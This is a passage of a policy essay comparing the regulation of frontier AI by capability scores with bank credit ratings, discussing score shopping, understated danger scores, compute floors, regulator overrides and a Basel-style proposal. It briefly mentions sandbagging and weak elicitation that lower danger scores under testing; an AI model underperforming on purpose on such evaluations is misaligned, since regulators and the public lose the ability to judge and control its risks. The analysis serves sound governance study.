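The biggest difference from credit ratings is that an AI developer wants a low score from the regulator and a high one for its customers, while a borrower wants a high grade from everyone. The same AA appeals to investors and reduces the capital a bank must hold against the loan. Dave and colleagues describe how customers use scores to judge abilities they can't assess themselves, and how funders move money toward the models that score best. Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena show how strong the incentive to score well is. According to simulations that Dave and colleagues cite, testing 20 variants raises the expected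 best score on that ranking by about 50 points.

If customers and regulators rely on the same published score, each group limits how far the developer can distort it. Suppose, in an invented example, that heavier duties cost $50 million and begin at a score of 160, and that each point of published score brings in $15 million of sales. The developer of a model that would score 165 would lose $75 million in sales by dropping 5 points to escape the duties, so it reports the true score. If the model would score 162, dropping 2 points would lose only $30 million, so the developer gains by understating the score. Understatement is profitable up to about 3.3 points above the threshold. Real sales don't rise evenly with a score, since first place is probably worth much more than third. But the example suggests that the risk of losing customers would deter developers of clear leaders from understating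 their scores, while other models would cluster just under the threshold.

The discipline fails when regulators and customers look at different numbers. For example, the insurers in Thomas McGuire's 1995 account could show their regulator a high grade and still earn a high yield, because the capital rule ignored the yield. The practice continues. Segram (2026) recounts that Colm Kelleher, the chair of UBS, warned in late 2025 of "ratings arbitrage" by insurers in private credit.

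Separate tests for danger and usefulness would create the same gap in AI. Hardly any customer chooses a coding assistant for its knowledge of biological weapons, so a developer loses few sales if its model scores poorly on a test of that knowledge. Cybersecurity is an intermediate case, because companies pay for models that find flaws in their software.

Yet general scores can miss specific dangers, which is a good reason to test for those dangers separately. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes two triggers, one based on general capability and the other on safety benchmarks. Only models that pass a capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would undergo the costlier safety tests. Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off, though this too is inference, because customers do the least to keep scores accurate on the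 tests most relevant to danger.

Models that a company uses only internally have no customers. Mehta argues that these deserve attention first, because companies often use their most capable versions internally before release and most rules take effect only at release. A developer still tests such a model to decide what work to give it, so the developer has an honest score in its records. Basel requires a bank to use the same ratings for its capital as for its own risk management. An AI law could copy this by basing a model's tier on the highest score its developer has shown to customers, investors or its own managers. Developers would probably respond by publishing less and writing less down.

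Insurers could also want accurate scores. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that they can't yet price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment. Unlike the life insurers that benefit from inflated credit ratings, an insurer that pays for damage caused by a model loses money if the model's danger score is too low.

### Few developers, fast change and rare harms

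Bank regulators turned to private credit ratings partly because banks lend to thousands of companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more favorable to private bodies, but it also expects that the law could track so few firms without a large increase in state capacity.

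But with few developers, evaluators also have few clients, just as rating agencies had few arrangers to work for. A small number of companies can still produce many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's compute threshold within months.

AI also changes faster than credit. Mehta measures AI cycles in weeks to quarters, while Basel's check on a lenient rating agency takes about four years to confirm a second consecutive breach. By then, a developer may have replaced its models several times. Frequent releases could also strengthen a developer's influence over evaluators, because each new model is another contract to win or lose, as each new deal was for the rating agencies.

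Rare harms make AI capability scores hard to test, as they do credit ratings. Ordinary company defaults are common enough to test a rating, but financial crises are not. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites data in which a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If every year carried that risk independently, 62% of twenty-year periods would contain no crisis. AAA ratings on mortgage securities seemed accurate for years before they failed in such a crisis. A period without an AI catastrophe would be equally weak evidence that the line between capability tiers is in the right place.

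Bank supervisors at least have a reference default rate for each grade. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management usually starts from an explicit level of tolerable risk, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds and measure added risk against inconsistent baselines. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure alone, 28% can with last year's model and 30% can with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points of risk compared with no model, but 2 compared with last year's. A regulator would have to choose a baseline before it could judge whether a score was too lenient.

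Governments can also test AI models themselves, whereas the Federal Reserve conceded that supervisors lack the resources to rate individual assets. Lawmakers disagree about whether governments should do this testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies deploy them, even internally, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

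### Three designs and one model

The banking record suggests several ways to keep biased scores from putting models in the wrong tier. Suppose again that heavier duties begin at a score of 160 and that each evaluator's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer has a model with a true score of 162, so it belongs in the upper tier. Another model has a true score of 158, so giving it the heavier duties would be a false alarm. Both models took 3 × 10^25 operations to train.

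| Design | 162 model escapes the heavier duties | 158 model gets them by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One honest score | 16% | 16% |
| Developer submits the lowest of three scores | 40% | 0.4% |
| Law uses the highest of three scores | 0.4% | 40% |
| Compute floor at 10^25, plus one score | 0% | 100% |
| Compute floor at 10^26, plus one score | 16% | 16% |
| One score, and the regulator reviews close cases | 7% | 7% |

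The probabilities follow from the invented figures and the assumption that errors are independent. They show how the designs compare, but not how often real evaluators would be wrong.

When two ratings differ, Basel makes a bank use the worse one. The equivalent for AI is to use the highest of several danger scores, which reverses the bias from shopping around. This works only if every evaluator reports directly to the regulator. If the developer could consult five evaluators and submit only the three lowest scores, the 162 model's chance of escape would rise from 0.4% to 3%. Even with three evaluators reporting directly, that chance would be one in eight if weak elicitation lowered every score by 2 points.

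This approach also causes false alarms, and there could be many if most models belong below the line. If a regulator tested 40 models like the 158 one and 5 like the 162 one, it would put about 21 in the upper tier, including 16 that didn't belong there. Vanschoren warns that classifying too many models could burden smaller companies in particular, while classifying too few leaves serious dangers unaddressed. Running three evaluations instead of one also costs more and takes more time from scarce experts.

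Under a compute floor, a large training run would put a model in the upper tier whatever it scored, and a high score would put a smaller model there too. Developers can't shop for a lower count of operations. But the result depends on where the floor is set. The European figure of 10^25 operations catches both models, while the Californian figure of 10^26 catches neither, so their tier would depend on their scores.

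*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little concern, but a fixed floor would give their developers no way to avoid its duties. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter rather than a binding floor, partly because models for different media use vastly different amounts of it. Like Basel's due diligence rule, the design also discourages extra analysis. A developer below the floor would have no reason to ask for a test that could only add duties, so the regulator would need to order one.

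A regulator with the **power to override** can move a model up or down from the default tier set by its score. If the regulator reviews every model scoring within 3 points of the line and decides correctly 90% of the time, as the table assumes, both kinds of error fall by more than half. The regulator would have to review about 69% of models like these two, but a far smaller share of models well away from the line.

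The benefit depends on the regulator using its power to override scores. American insurance regulators expect to override ratings only in egregious cases. If an AI regulator reviewed only one in ten of the close cases, each error rate would be about 15%, barely better than with no review. Allowing the regulator to move models down also gives developers someone new to lobby. Allowing it only to move them up avoids this, but leaves false alarms from high scores uncorrected.

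### Graduated duties, a government score or no score

Duties could rise with the score instead of starting all at once. Suppose they cost nothing at 155 and $5 million more for each point, up to $50 million at 165. A developer that understated its score by a point would save $5 million but, with the earlier figures, lose $15 million in sales, so it would never gain by holding back. If customers ignored the test, developers of all models between those scores would still have a small incentive to hold back. American insurers' narrower risk categories had a similar effect. Some duties are also hard to divide, such as waiting for approval before a release.

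If the government runs the scoring, the evaluator no longer needs the developer's money, but sandbagging is still possible. The main constraint is staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a required assessment is only as effective as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, allows. If the center could assess ten models a quarter and companies finished fifteen, five would have to wait or go untested. Mehta warns that an agency with this much power could punish companies that fall out of political favor. Proposed protections include judicial review, limits on how the state may use the data, and a date when the agency's mandate expires unless legislators renew it.

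Lawmakers can also do without a score, and most have. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Its duties vary with the developer's size, in tiers described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. This could cover internal models and leaves no score to manipulate. But it ignores differences in risk, as the flat American risk weight for companies does, because it treats a developer's harmless and dangerous models alike. It could also miss a small company that builds on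 someone else's model.

California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's version, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state verifies what they say about them, as a way to gather evidence.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general case for waiting. Specific rules are easier to enforce but soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking, so the paper recommends starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties watch compliance closely, and adding rules as knowledge improves. This proposal assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If regulators cannot judge this,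 the company ends up judging itself. Letting banks decide which borrowers are investment grade has the same weakness.

### Proposals that borrow from Basel

Mehta's proposal takes the most from bank regulation. It covers models that developers use internally, would begin as a voluntary pilot, and translates six parts of the post-crisis rules:

| Bank rules | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital that rises with risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models |
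| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would threaten the system | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities rise quickly |
| Public disclosure of risks | Disclosure of compute, test results and incidents |
| "Living wills" for failing banks | Plans for shutting down or retiring dangerous models |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with its own AI experts |

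The counterpart of risk-weighted assets is "effective compute-at-risk":

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would have a figure of 10^25. If a competitor then built a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the model's autonomy would fall to 0.25 and its figure would halve, even though the model had not changed. Mehta considers this appropriate, but using such a scale for a legal tier would repeat a weakness of credit grades, whose meaning also shifted from year to year. The AI Act has a similar problem because, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

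Developers would have a reason to choose low values for autonomy and reach, as banks choose favorable assumptions in their own models. Basel limits this with a 72.5% floor on modeled risk-weighted assets. Mehta would publish standard tables for the two factors as a floor, require companies to disclose both their own figure and the standard one, and let third parties audit the difference. A dangerous test result could lead to tighter controls immediately, before the slower measures change.

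The proposal also penalizes developers for restricting evaluators, which usually benefits them. It counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access, and a low total leads to heavier controls. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent experts count as 1,000 if they can see the model's inner workings, but as 200 if they can only send it questions. Hours still measure effort, and a company could buy many unproductive ones. Mehta suggests discounting the hours of evaluators who repeat each other's work.

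Mehta acknowledges that the analogy fails in some respects. An auditor can check that a bank's balance sheet adds up, but capability has no such accounts. No market continually reprices the risk that an AI company poses, and no central bank could rescue the system after a failure. Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers might look rigorous without the conditions that make them work, and answers that pilots would calibrate the measures before anyone relied on them. The planned exercises simulate incidents such as the theft of a model and time how quickly companies and officials respond. They would show whether the reporting system works, but a fast response to a simulated theft is little evidence that effective compute-at-risk predicts harm.
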